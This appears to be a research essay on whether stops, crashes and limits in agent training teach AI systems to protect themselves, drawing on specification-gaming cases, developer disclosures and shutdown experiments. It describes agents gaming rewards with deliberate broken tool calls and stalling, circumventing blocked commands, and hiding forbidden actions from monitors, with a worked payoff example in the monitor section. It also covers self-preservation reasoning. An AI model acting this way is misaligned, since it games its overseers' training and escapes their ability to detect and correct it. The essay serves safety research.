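Cursor reports that this training made users keep the agent's edits 2.28% more often and send dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. ZenML's summary of a discussion among Cursor's team lists other signals the team considered, including whether users switch to another model or leave the product. The team was wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because the people who press them may not be typical users.

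It is unclear from these measures whether pressing stop counts as a loss. A user who stops the agent before it edits anything leaves no edit to keep or reject. The stop probably counts against the agent indirectly if the user then writes an annoyed message, but if the user closes the editor without writing anything, the session may drop out of the data.

The consequences of a stop depend on how the trainer scores it. Suppose the agent scores +1 when the user is satisfied, and −1 when the user is dissatisfied or stops it. An agent that was about to deliver bad work loses nothing by being stopped, since it would have scored −1 anyway, but one that was about to deliver good work loses 2 points. The pressure to avoid being stopped therefore comes from users who stop work they would have liked, perhaps because they misunderstood it or ran out of patience.

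This should mostly teach an agent to work quickly and explain itself clearly. But a user's decision to stop depends on what the agent writes, so the agent can influence this kind of interruption in a way that it can't influence a container crash. It could make its work look more promising than it is, or make a risky change before the user has time to object. Both would lower the chance of a stop without improving the work. Cursor has not reported either behavior.

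Leaving the stopped sessions out of the update would cause a different problem, one that Cursor has already had with malformed tool calls. AI Beat's *the agent learns to dodge* (2026) recounts that Cursor originally filtered these calls out of its training data. Composer then learned to write them on purpose when a task was hard, because a filtered response couldn't receive a negative reward.

Cut-off answers spread in much the same way in Zhou and colleagues' experiment when they were excluded from training. At Cursor, the baseline may have added to the effect. A real user makes each request only once, so the trainer can't compare eight attempts at the same task and may have to use the average score over many different tasks as the baseline. Attempts at hard tasks mostly score below that average. If valid attempts at them average −0.4 against a baseline of 0, each update makes valid attempts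 less likely but doesn't directly penalize broken calls, so broken calls make up a growing share of responses.

The same could happen with stopped sessions. An agent that expects to fail would do better if the user stopped it, so training could gradually favour behaviour that makes users stop it on hard tasks. Scoring stops the same as failures would remove that incentive, but it would also give the agent a reason to avoid being stopped when its work is going well. A trainer could look at what the user did next, since someone who stops an agent and then keeps most of its work was probably not dissatisfied.

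## Game-playing agents that pause or stall to avoid losing

Programs that play video games provide the clearest examples of software putting off an ending. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, collects many of them in a public list, introduced in *Specification gaming examples in AI*. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that meets the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Some of the programs on the list learned their behaviour over many attempts, while others searched ahead for good moves, a method that can avoid a loss without any training.

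### The program that paused Tetris

The best-known case is a search program. Murphy (2013), in *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, describes software that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System by reading the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. It starts from a short recording of Murphy playing the game. From this it picks out groups of bytes that tend to go up during play, such as the score or Mario's position, and it treats a rise in those bytes as progress. It then chooses its inputs as follows:

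1. The program keeps 40 possible futures. Each is a sequence of button presses lasting 50 to 800 frames, or about 0.8 to 13 seconds, which it builds mostly from pieces of Murphy's recording.
2. It takes the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
3. It plays each candidate in an emulator, tries all 40 futures from that point and checks how far the chosen bytes have risen.
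4. It commits to the candidate with the best prospects.
5. It replaces the worst futures with random ones or altered copies of the best one, and starts again.

The program adjusts how often it tries each button sequence, but it doesn't train a policy on rewards from many games. It avoids disasters by running the emulator forward to find them, then restoring the earlier state.

Murphy's program never completed a line in Tetris, and it stacked the pieces worse than random play would, perhaps because each placed piece earns a few points. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed pause and never resumed. It could pause because Murphy had pressed the pause button in the recording to get through the opening menus. Pausing probably even counted as slight progress, since some of the bytes the program tracked were counters that rise with every frame. Murphy had met this problem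 during development, when "press no buttons" sometimes took over all the futures the program considered, so he limited how much weight any one sequence could gain.

In Bubble Bobble, a game about dinosaurs that trap monsters in bubbles, the program used the pause more productively. On its last life it paused for about a thousand frames, or 17 seconds, until it found a promising sequence of moves by chance, then resumed and killed three monsters. But it had wasted its earlier lives, apparently because dying was a quick way to get back to a corner of the screen. It had no general tendency to stay alive, and avoided a death only when the death lowered its chosen bytes within the few seconds it could look ahead.

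### Agents that learned to stall

Training has produced similar behaviour in the Atari game Tennis. Harb and Precup (2017), in *Investigating Recurrence and Eligibility Traces in Deep Q-Networks*, trained a DQN, a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the value of each action. The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, from −24 to 24, and the agent never got above 0. Harb and Precup watched its matches and found that it kept hitting the ball back and forth with its opponent until the timer ran out. Its final score depended on how many points it lost before it started doing this.

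The agent had not learned how to win a point, so it did best by preventing either side from scoring. Harb and Precup suspect that winning was hard to learn because the reward comes only after the ball has passed the opponent and the agent rarely received it. Versions of the network with a memory did learn to beat the opponent, though one of them twice went back to delaying after it had learned to win.

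Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) report in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* that some agents learn to do nothing in Tennis and Pitfall, for example by never serving in Tennis. Random play in these games loses far more points than it wins, so early in training an agent scores best by standing still.

An agent can also learn to delay because its designer rewards delay directly. In 2018 a hobbyist trained a simulated robotic arm to keep a pancake in a pan. The arm got a small reward for every frame, and the attempt ended when the pancake hit the floor. The arm learned to fling the pancake as far as possible, which kept it in the air longer. Holding it in the pan would have earned more reward, but training had converged on throwing.

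The same hobbyist then built a robot that carried butter to a plate and earned a reward for being close to it. The robot stopped just short of the plate, because reaching it would have ended the session and the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a similar agent, which Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 to play Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to cross a ladder to fetch a key, but its learned reward function also gave it credit for reaching the top rung. It stayed there indefinitely, since completing the level would have ended the game. Both cases show that an agent may put off success as well as loss if continuing earns more reward.

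In *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, Mohan (2025) describes an agent that stalled in a new tennis simulator. It avoided all risk and kept rallying defensively, so matches repeatedly reached a cap of 750 steps. Mohan added a penalty for unfinished matches, raised the penalty per step and let the score decide any match that reached the cap. The final agent won at least 98% of its matches, but about 60% of its rally shots were still defensive lobs, compared with 5–15% for professional players.

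Stalling may be only part of the reason the agent lobs. Before any adjustment for fatigue or the opponent's skill, a lob in this simulator wins the point 6% of the time and loses it 5% of the time, while an aggressive shot wins 16% of the time and loses 15%. A player who only lobs would therefore win 55% of points (6/11), and one who only attacks would win 52% (16/31). The reward function that Mohan prints also gives 0.05 for every shot that keeps a rally going. That adds about 0.40 per point for the player who lobs and 0.11 for the one who attacks, though winning with an aggressive shot earns a separate bonus.

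Krakovna's list also includes stranger ways of avoiding a loss. An agent playing Road Runner killed itself at the end of the first level to avoid losing in the second. For a 2008 strategy game, developers evolved computer players by deleting losers more often than winners, and several players evolved ways to crash the game. A crash presumably left no defeat on record, so selection favoured crashing, much as Cursor's filter favoured broken tool calls.

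### How game environments prevent stalling

Designers mostly respond by penalizing idle steps or by ending the attempt when the game stops advancing. Both measures appear in NetHack, a long dungeon game. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) describes tasks that deduct 0.001 from the reward whenever an action fails to advance the game's clock, as when the agent walks into a wall or browses a menu. According to *Syllabus* (2024), the version for a public competition also ends the episode if the clock stands still for 150 of the agent's steps. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses the same 150-step limit in a training environment for language agents, along with a cap of 5,000 steps.

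The deduction for idling is only 1 point per 1,000 steps, while one of the tasks gives 100 points for reaching a staircase. The deduction can discourage an agent from wasting steps when nothing else is at stake, but it wouldn't outweigh a serious loss.

An agent can also wait in ways that count as play. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes a trained NetHack agent that learned a three-key command to rest and heal for 99 timesteps. Resting moves the clock forward, so neither rule applies. That seems right, because healing is sensible in NetHack. But an agent can also collect points by staying on the first level and killing weak monsters as they appear, and a rule about the clock would not stop that either.

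For Atari games, Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ending an episode after five minutes without any reward, but otherwise setting almost no limit on its length. This saves computing time, but an agent that refuses to serve in Tennis would still score 0, which is better than losing. A penalty for unfinished matches, such as Mohan's, addresses the incentive to stall more directly.

When a language model trains by playing against itself, both sides may learn to settle for draws. In *GameSmith* (2026), a draw gives both players 0, and a game enters the training set only if at least 25% of test matches between two simple programs have a winner. On three fixed games used for comparison, draws rose from about 10% to 25–31% during training. The increase isn't necessarily due to stalling, since two good players of Tic-Tac-Toe will always draw.

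Some designers still reward survival on purpose. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that can read images, bases 10% of its Pong score on how many steps the model survives. Many of the models never win a point, so a score based only on points would hardly distinguish them. A model trained on this combined score could gain a little by prolonging rallies.

### Language models that go in circles

Clear cases of language models stalling to avoid defeat are hard to find. Language models waste many steps in games and puzzles, but they usually gain nothing by it.

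In the boat race from the gridworlds, Çağatan and Zhao found that GPT-5-mini, which had not been trained on the task, moved back and forth between two cells from step 36 until the 50-step limit. The model mentioned the oscillation in its written reasoning but continued. It was collecting a reward from one tile and had no loss to avoid. It also scored poorly on the reward it could observe, averaging 9.4 points, compared with 24.1 for a Qwen model that sailed around the track.

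*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that a model trying to open a puzzle box often repeated the same series of actions until it had used up its allowance. Conditions with more of these loops had lower success rates (correlation −0.69). *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) counted how often an agent made exactly the same tool call at least three times in a row. One model did so in 12.4% of samples and another in 28.9%. In one sample, the agent announced at turn 71 that it was giving up, but it was stuck in a loop and kept repeating the announcement without managing to end the attempt.

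Training tends to reduce this waste. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes only two runs with a small Qwen model, one with a penalty that reduced repeated observations and one without. Between training steps 25 and 100, the average game shortened from about 47 steps to 38.5 without the penalty and 35.2 with it. In *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), an agent that navigates screens went too far. Most of its reward depended on the last turn, and it learned to raise its reward with much shorter outputs. The designers fixed this by giving it fewer kinds of action.

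In a16z's *I Built TetrisBench, Where LLMs Compete at Playing Tetris*, language models play by writing a function that scores the possible placements for a piece. The function can only select a placement, so it can't pause the game.

### When stalling pays

The agents that stalled to avoid losing had four things in common. The ending, or whatever came before it, was a loss. The loss came up often. The agent had an action that delayed it, and the delay cost nothing. A coding rollout differs on most of these points:

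| Condition | Tetris and Atari Tennis | Coding rollout |
|---|---|---|
| The ending is a loss | Game over, or more lost points | Usually the agent submits its work, which may earn the full reward |
| It comes up often | A weak player loses constantly | Limits apply to every rollout, but crashes are much rarer |
| An action delays it | Pausing, or keeping the ball in play | Idle commands use up steps or time, so they bring the limit closer |
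| Delay costs nothing | True until the timer runs out | Delay uses up a budget that the agent needs for its work |

The first condition matters most. Let −L be the score an agent expects if it plays on and loses, s the score it gets if a limit stops it first, and c the cost of each step of delay. Stalling for N steps is better than losing when

s − cN > −L

In Atari Tennis, an agent that never serves gets an s of 0, delaying carries no penalty, and L can be as high as 24. In a coding rollout with a reward of 0 or 1, failing already earns 0, so L is 0. Stalling without a working patch also earns at most 0, so it can't beat failing. On average, it earns p less than a real attempt that passes with probability p.

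Discounting also works differently in the two settings. With a discount factor γ below 1, a loss counts for less the later it comes, so an agent gains by delaying it. Rewards shrink at the same rate. *SLEA-RL* (2026) uses a single reward R, either 0 or 1, at the final step T, and its value at step t is γ^(T − t) R. Since R is never negative, an agent can't increase this value by delaying the final step.

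The second condition affects learned behaviour more than search. Murphy's program only had to find the end of the game in simulated futures, whereas the Tennis agents learned from points they had actually lost. A coding agent usually can't rewind its sandbox to see what happens after a crash, so training would need to include enough real crashes for the agent to learn from them.

The Tennis agents also didn't resist being cut off. The time limit helped them by ending matches before they could lose more points, so they had no reason to disable it. Their stalling is evidence that training can teach an agent to avoid losses, but poor evidence that training teaches agents to resist interruption.

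Some ways of rewarding tool-using agents recreate the conditions for stalling. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) assumes a single reward at the end of the rollout, so an agent earns nothing by keeping busy. But *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) also rewards intermediate steps, partly on the judgement of another language model. It warns that if the judge expects repeated attempts at a fix, the agent can rerun the same test several times for credit. It therefore deducts a point for steps with repeated or empty commands.

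The forum post *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that a model trained in many environments without a simulated user could learn to "never stop, no matter what". If giving up earns 0 and continuing has any chance of success, an agent should use every step it has. But it would do so to look for a reward, perhaps by exploiting a flaw in the grader, and not to put off a loss.

Masking is more like Murphy's pause button, because an agent that is going to fail can avoid the penalty for a wrong patch by never submitting one. Stalled rollouts could then become more common, as cut-off answers did in Zhou and colleagues' experiment.

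## What developers have disclosed about their training environments

The most detailed accounts of what happens to a rollout when its container crashes are in papers about training software and technical reports on open-weight models. Companies that keep their weights private mostly publish system cards, which describe how a model behaves in tests and what safeguards surround it. OpenAI's recent system cards and safety posts contain little about crashes but a good deal about who can stop a training run and why.

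The table compares seven developers that have published at least some details. Z.ai is the company behind GLM-5.

| Developer | Training environments | Crashes, stops and disturbances | Related figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Web research, software tasks | Retries failed web requests, then uses a backup search service | Long start-up failures in 7 of 60 training iterations |
| Amazon | Software repair, 24–88 task images per run | Retries infrastructure failures, then draws a new sample | 0.3–30.5% of starts failed, depending on the campaign |
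| DeepSeek | Containers and small virtual machines | Resumes rollouts that its scheduler paused; counts a crash the agent caused as a failure | About 3 million sandboxes a day on one unit of 160 machines |
| Kuaishou | Over 100,000 software environments in 12 languages | Adds command failures and cut-off output on purpose | Sandbox failures in about 16% of sampled rollouts, later below 2% |
| Meituan | Over 10,000 environments in more than 20 domains | Adds faulty tools and ambiguous requests on purpose | Up to 32,000 environments at once |
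| OpenAI | Offline environments; coding tasks with a simulated user | Stops the work if a model gets online; has the user make conflicting edits | Model output stops within 35 seconds of an instruction |
| Z.ai | Over 10,000 software environments in nine languages | Excludes rollouts lost to environment crashes | Over 90% of containers for terminal tasks built correctly |

The figure that matters most for the argument about self-protection is the share of rollouts that were interrupted while the agent was working and that the trainer then counted as failures, and none of the figures above measures it.

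### Why rules are easier to find than rates

A developer can publish its rule for handling crashes in one sentence, but it has to count crashes to publish how often they happen. Z.ai logs why rollouts fail, so some developers evidently keep count. Masters and colleagues audited 50 repositories and found none that reports failure counts next to its scores, so other developers may have no figure to publish.

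Developers who publish failure rates often do so to support an argument. Amazon's engineers wrote their paper to present a sandbox service, parts of which they plan to release as open source, so the paper is about the service's reliability. Kuaishou's developers argue that training infrastructure limits coding agents more than model size does, and they report failure rates before and after a repair. Teams have little reason to publish a rate if their sandboxes always worked, and no rate to publish if they never checked. The published rates are therefore a poor sample of the field, and averaging them would not give a typical rate.

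All 122 training runs behind Amazon's counts used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and Yan and colleagues say the training runs in their paper use Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba. Amazon's other training on the same sandbox service may have quite different failure rates.

Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* describes in unusual detail how the company builds environments. One agent writes a script that installs a project and runs its tests, and a second agent runs the script in a clean sandbox. The system accepts an environment only if it finds more than 90% of the expected tests and gets the same results on repeated runs. Templates and a library of earlier successes raised the share of projects the system could set up from 16.5% to 57.2%.

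The developers make their environments repeatable, but they also disturb them on purpose with missing software, commands that fail temporarily, truncated output and noisy logs. They want the agent to keep diagnosing the problem instead of stopping at the first sign of failure. Like Meituan's faulty tools, this rewards persistence. The report describes the disturbances alongside its methods for preparing training data, so some may not occur during reinforcement learning.

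How much a developer discloses can also depend on which document one reads. Z.ai's technical report describes its environments and its rule for crashes, but the public model card for *GLM-5* mentions neither. The card does specify the limits for its benchmark results:

- On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the model had two hours per task in one agent program, with at most 16 processors and 32 GB of memory. In another program, Z.ai removed the time limit because of the speed at which the model generated text.
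- On CyberGym, a security benchmark, each task had a limit of 250 minutes.
- On τ²-Bench, Z.ai adjusted the prompt because simulated users sometimes ended the conversation too early and caused the agent to fail.

The last item is an interruption that lowered the model's score until the developer removed it. Developers have a clear reason to publish such details for evaluations, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing the conditions that produced it. They have less reason to do so for training, since nobody publicly compares training runs in the same way. Training limits also can't be inferred from evaluation limits, because developers may set much shorter limits in training to save computing time.

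### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish about incentives

The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is three short paragraphs long. It explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. It doesn't disclose how many environments OpenAI used, what kind they were, what limits applied to a rollout or how OpenAI handled crashes. OpenAI has used much the same wording since at least December 2025, when its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* also referred to training on "diverse datasets". The card that introduced GPT-5.6 uses the same phrase.

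OpenAI also states in the Astra card that it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions when they come up in training tasks. It says this when describing a test it built after its agents broke into a third party's systems while attempting a security benchmark called ExploitGym. The test uses the hardest ExploitGym problems and adds a tempting target that the agent is not supposed to attack. OpenAI did not build training environments to match this test, so it treats Astra's good result as evidence that what Astra learned from other tasks carried over to this one.

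The same card reports that the model reasoned about its own grading, which OpenAI calls metagaming, slightly more often as training progressed, though the increase varied between datasets. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites the system card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as reporting hidden awareness of being graded in about 24% of training episodes in coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit. This second-hand figure deserves some caution, and it concerns graders, not interruptions. But an agent that thinks about its grader is better placed to work out that a stop could reduce its reward.

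Anthropic has published little else about how it trained that generation of models. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary on a site run by the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed.

Outsiders can see that a model's behaviour changed but can't tell which part of its training changed it. In an OpenAI test that begins just after an automatic reviewer has blocked a command, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of rollouts at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by repeating a similar command, and Astra never did. In another test, where the environment itself refuses access, the figures were 64% for Sol and 19% for Astra. OpenAI attributes Astra's better alignment to changes at every stage of training, from selecting pretraining text to grading rollouts. These results would show that agents can learn to accept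 interference if Astra encountered many blocked commands in training and was rewarded for accepting them, or that acceptance can develop without such practice if it encountered none.

### Training runs that OpenAI paused

OpenAI has disclosed more about stopping whole training runs. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some frontier training, including some of Astra's, after the ExploitGym incident. During the pause, engineers isolated the training systems more strictly and expanded monitoring. OpenAI held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer, until their environments met higher safety and security standards. It restarted one large run on 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments when it published the post on 1 September.

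The pause, like any stop of an entire training run, gave the agents no reason to behave differently unless OpenAI made it affect their rewards. Astra had no part in the incident, so nothing it did in training could have prevented the pause.

Later that month, OpenAI proposed making some of these checks routine. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The proposed guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents. This documentation would be a natural place to record how the trainer scores a stopped rollout, though a developer could keep it private.

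### Stops that a monitor triggers

OpenAI can also stop work in response to what an agent does. Its monitoring now covers every use of Astra with tools, including training runs, and alerts people who can stop the work. On 18 November, OpenAI described further measures in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a Japanese news report on that post, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI trains its models in environments without an internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, model output stops within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

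If a rollout lasted as long as DeepSeek's median container and took as many turns as a typical software rollout on *RollArt*, each turn would last 21 to 35 seconds. The agent would then have only one or two more turns to react before the stop took effect.

Amazon's engineers once checked six sandboxes with a label that was supposed to block outgoing network access. All six could reach the internet, because the software that created them had never installed the network rules. In a sandbox like that, an agent that wasn't trying to escape could trigger an automatic stop by trying to install an ordinary software package.

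What an agent learns from such a stop depends on how the trainer scores the stopped rollout. Suppose an agent's honest attempts at a task pass half the time, while a forbidden route, such as downloading the answer, passes 80% of the time unless a monitor stops the rollout.

- If a stop scores 0, the forbidden route earns less than honest work once the monitor catches more than 37.5% of the attempts.
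- If a stop scores −1, the monitor needs to catch only about 17%.
- If the trainer drops stopped rollouts before taking the group mean, the forbidden route still appears to pass 80% of the time. With a monitor that catches half the attempts, and an agent that uses each route equally often, honest work has an average advantage of −0.1 per attempt and the forbidden route +0.1.

The usual rule for random crashes would therefore work badly here. But a penalty also has a drawback, because the agent can avoid it either by working honestly or by taking the forbidden route and hiding it. If a stop scores 0 and the monitor catches 90% of open attempts but only 20% of hidden ones, an open attempt earns 0.08 on average, honest work 0.5 and a hidden attempt 0.64. Hiding from the monitor is a form of self-protection, and none of the crashes or budget limits described earlier gives an agent such a direct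 reason to do it.

The example assumes that the monitor stops a single rollout. If it stops a whole job, the update can't single out the agent that caused the stop.

OpenAI found that Astra can sometimes evade monitors when researchers instruct it to. In one test, telling the model that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write much less, which occasionally let it avoid detection. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward or punish the content of the model's reasoning to any significant degree, which removes one way training could teach concealment. But a penalty for being caught could still teach it indirectly, because a monitor that reads the reasoning is less likely to catch an agent that writes less.

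How often a monitor would stop a rollout depends heavily on its threshold and on the task. OpenAI had Astra redo the last turn of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and ran a monitor on the results:

| Situation | Share flagged or attacking |
|---|---|
| Astra, ordinary coding tasks, serious flags | 0.063%, or about one in 1,600 |
| Astra, ordinary coding tasks, minor flags | 13.6%, or about one in seven |
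| GPT-5.6 Sol, hardest ExploitGym tasks, attacks on the off-limits target | 55.4% |
| Astra, hardest ExploitGym tasks, attacks on the off-limits target | 0% |

These test results are only a rough guide to training. On ordinary tasks, a monitor that stopped only serious violations would seldom stop any rollout in a group of eight. On very hard tasks, a model like Sol could be stopped in half its rollouts, which would be more than enough for the model to learn whatever behaviour avoids being stopped. An agent early in training might also break the rules more often than the finished model.

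### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a standard form. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is a completed example. The form covers six sources of data: public datasets, private datasets from third parties, crawled websites, users, synthetic data, and anything else. It has no field for reinforcement-learning environments.

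The form describes training in terms of the data a model read, but an environment is a program that responds to what the model does. OpenAI reported more than 10 trillion tokens of text. Developers may leave "dynamic datasets" out of these estimates, a category that could plausibly include text an agent produces during training. OpenAI lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 under synthetic data as models that generated material for Astra. It also mentions, under other sources, data that its staff and vendors created, including examples of office work that experienced professionals helped produce. Some of this data may have become tasks in an environment, but readers can't tell from the form.

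A developer could truthfully fill in every field of the form without revealing whether a crash scores 0 or whether a user pressing stop lowers the agent's reward. OpenAI states that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, depending on their privacy settings, but it is unclear whether stops lower the reward there or for Cursor's Composer.

OpenAI also states on the form that it has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, but the form's question covers only the code's copyright commitments. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation of their training process for regulators, but doesn't require them to publish it. A regulator may therefore be able to find out how a developer scores interrupted rollouts when the public can't.

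### From open systems to closed ones

Findings about random infrastructure failures probably apply reasonably well to closed developers, because refused container requests and full disks don't depend on whether a company later publishes the model's weights. Anthropic tested a Claude model, which is closed, under different memory limits and found that its containers also crash for ordinary reasons. The exact crash rate hardly matters for what the agent learns, since random crashes only weaken the update.

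Rates of crashes that the agent causes are harder to apply to other models, because they depend on the commands a model tends to run, how long it works and what its sandbox permits. A stronger model might crash its sandbox less often because it makes fewer mistakes, or more often because it attempts more ambitious things. Most of the detailed open accounts cover models with 8 to 35 billion parameters doing software tasks that last minutes, while the leading closed models can work for much longer. If the risk per step is the same and the total risk stays small, a rollout ten times as long is nearly ten times as likely to be interrupted.

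One developer's scoring rules are no guide to another's, because each developer chooses its own. DeepSeek and Z.ai, for example, treat crashes differently. A closed developer could treat them as either company does, or could use different rules for coding and web tasks, as Zhang and colleagues do for coding and office work.

The largest gap is in what is known about monitor-triggered stops, since the open reports discussed here describe no equivalent. OpenAI would fill much of this gap if it disclosed how many training rollouts its monitors stop and what reward those rollouts get.

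## Whether self-protection needs exposure to interruption

The argument that interruptions in training make agents protect themselves has five premises:

1. Interruptions happen during training.
2. They lower the reward that the trainer uses to update the agent.
3. The agent's actions make them more or less likely.
4. The agent can perceive them coming.
5. What the agent learns from them carries over to people trying to stop it.

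For example, Riedl and Harrison imagine a robot that learns to lock a door because its trials then last longer. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) applies similar reasoning to games: an agent that trains in an open-ended game will probably avoid ending it, because it can't earn anything afterwards.

Neither case needs the last premise, because the stops in training are the same kind as those that matter later. Timeouts and crashed containers stop a language-model agent during training, but the worry is about how it will respond when a person stops it, so whatever it learns in training has to generalize much further.

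An agent can learn from interruptions without experiencing being off, because it learns from what it did before the stop. The forum post *why does advanced ai want not to be shut down* argues that ordinary training gives a network no information about being off. A network that gets no input has no loss to compute, and adding a constant to the loss leaves the update unchanged. Both points are correct. Similarly, adding 5 to every reward in a group of rollouts, including the interrupted rollout's, leaves every advantage unchanged. But the advantages do depend on the gap between the interrupted rollout's reward and the others', and a trainer that scores interruptions as 0 creates such a gap.

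Coding agents often get a lower reward when they hit a step, token or time limit, while most published rules exclude infrastructure crashes from the training update. An agent can finish before it reaches a limit, but it can rarely affect the mechanism that enforces the limit. Some agents can see a step counter, but crashes usually come without warning.

An agent can learn from interruptions without perceiving them, but perceiving them probably affects what carries over to new situations. An agent that has read "time limit exceeded" in thousands of rollouts might connect those words with a message announcing a shutdown, while an agent that has only learned that some commands lead to better results than others has little to connect with such a message.

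### Experiments that varied training

Riedl and Harrison varied exposure to interruption in a small grid world. The agent earns 10 points for each step it spends in a goal cell and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. A simulated person sometimes presses a button that takes control of the agent and moves it away from the goal. Each agent trained for 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

| When the person used the button | Total reward per trial | Did the agent disable the button? |
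|---|---|---|
| Never | 9,967 | No |
| Only after training | 5,655 | No |
| During training | 9,945 | Yes |

Disabling the button took only two extra steps. Each lowered the agent's score by 11 points, but its total was still 76% higher than if it had accepted the interruptions. A coding agent has far less to gain from avoiding a crash. In the earlier example, removing a 1% crash risk raised the average reward by about 1%.

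The agent that was interrupted only after training had almost no way to resist. It stored a value for each action in each position and could not reason about anything new. A language model has already been trained on text about off switches before its first rollout, so this result doesn't show that it would be safe without being interrupted during training.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, varied the reward instead. In their gridworlds, the agent collects coins until a timer shuts it down, and it can press a button to delay the shutdown. They designed a reward that falls if the agent keeps choosing the same run length. In attempt i, a coin of value c earns

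λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where k is the number of possible run lengths, a is how often the agent has already chosen this one, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9 and there are two lengths. An agent that chose the long run in its first two attempts gets 0.9 × c/m if it does so again, and 1.11 × c/m if it chooses the short one. Dividing by m removes the advantage of having more time to collect coins.

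Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly the agents divided their choices between run lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for an even split. Two kinds of agent scored 0.75 and 0.77 in gridworlds they had not trained on. A language model that answered multiple-choice questions about such worlds scored 0.96, equivalent to a split of about 62 to 38. Indifference to run length therefore carried over to new layouts, but the tests closely resembled the training.

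Indifference also has a drawback. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that an indifferent agent often takes the short run even when it could collect far more coins in the long one.

No published experiment appears to have varied how often a language-model agent was interrupted in training and then measured self-protection, so the evidence about language models is indirect. A researcher could train copies of one model on the same tasks, interrupt a different share of rollouts for each copy, score the interrupted rollouts as 0, and then ask each copy to stop partway through a new task.

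### From a timeout to a person

Avoiding a timeout and resisting a shutdown both keep a rollout going, but they have little else in common, because an agent that saves memory or writes faster code isn't disobeying anyone.

The habit agents learn most reliably from limits is to submit before the cut-off. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports similar behaviour. Partway through a set of maths problems, a Google DeepMind team told Gemini 2.5 Pro that its next request would shut it down. The model often tried to submit its answers early or save them. The team counted this as non-compliance because its strict measure required the model to go ahead with the shutdown at once. An agent that had learned to submit its work before a deadline would behave this way, but so would a sensible person who had never been timed out, so we can't infer much about where the behaviour came from.

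Better evidence on how narrow training spreads comes from Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, who were trying to make Anthropic's models behave well. They tested models in fictional situations that tempted them to do something harmful, in some cases to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of tests. They then trained it on different sets of written examples:

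- About 10,000 examples of a model behaving well in situations much like the tests lowered the rate only to 15%.
- Similar examples in which the model also explained its values lowered it to about 3%.
- Conversations in which the model advised a user on the *user's* ethical dilemma worked about as well as a set of test-like examples 28 times as large.

Training on examples of the right action had little effect even in situations nearly identical to the training ones, while training on good reasoning improved behavior in quite different situations. Similarity to the test was therefore a poor guide to which training would generalize. Scoring a timeout as 0 only makes some actions more likely than others, so its effects might not extend far beyond the original task.

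But agents often write out their reasoning before they act, and the update reinforces that text along with the actions. If an agent kept reasoning that it had to stay running no matter what, and those rollouts scored well, that reasoning might generalise further than any habit about memory. Good and bad behaviour may also generalise differently. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed rewards.

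*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports a case where an attitude to survival did spread. Researchers trained models on single answers that argued for the model's continued operation, for instance because shutdown would lose unfinished work. When tested in 36 longer scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events, the models argued for themselves in the same way. In one scenario, a help-desk assistant scored 8 out of 10 for self-preservation because it clearly argued for itself, though it neither refused nor deceived anyone. But the training answers were already about survival, so this required much less generalization than going from a memory limit to a shutdown would.

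### Inferring that shutdown would prevent a goal

An agent might protect itself even if its training never exposed it to interruption. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an agent with an objective will resist being switched off, because it can't pursue the objective afterwards. On this view, self-protection is a means to almost any end, an idea known as instrumental convergence.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021. They considered agents that act optimally for randomly drawn goals, and treated shutdown as a state an agent can never leave. Suppose a patient agent can shut down or settle permanently in any of nine other states, and its goal gives each state a random value. Shutdown is then the best choice for only one goal in ten. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sums up the intuition as "survival is power-seeking relative to dying".

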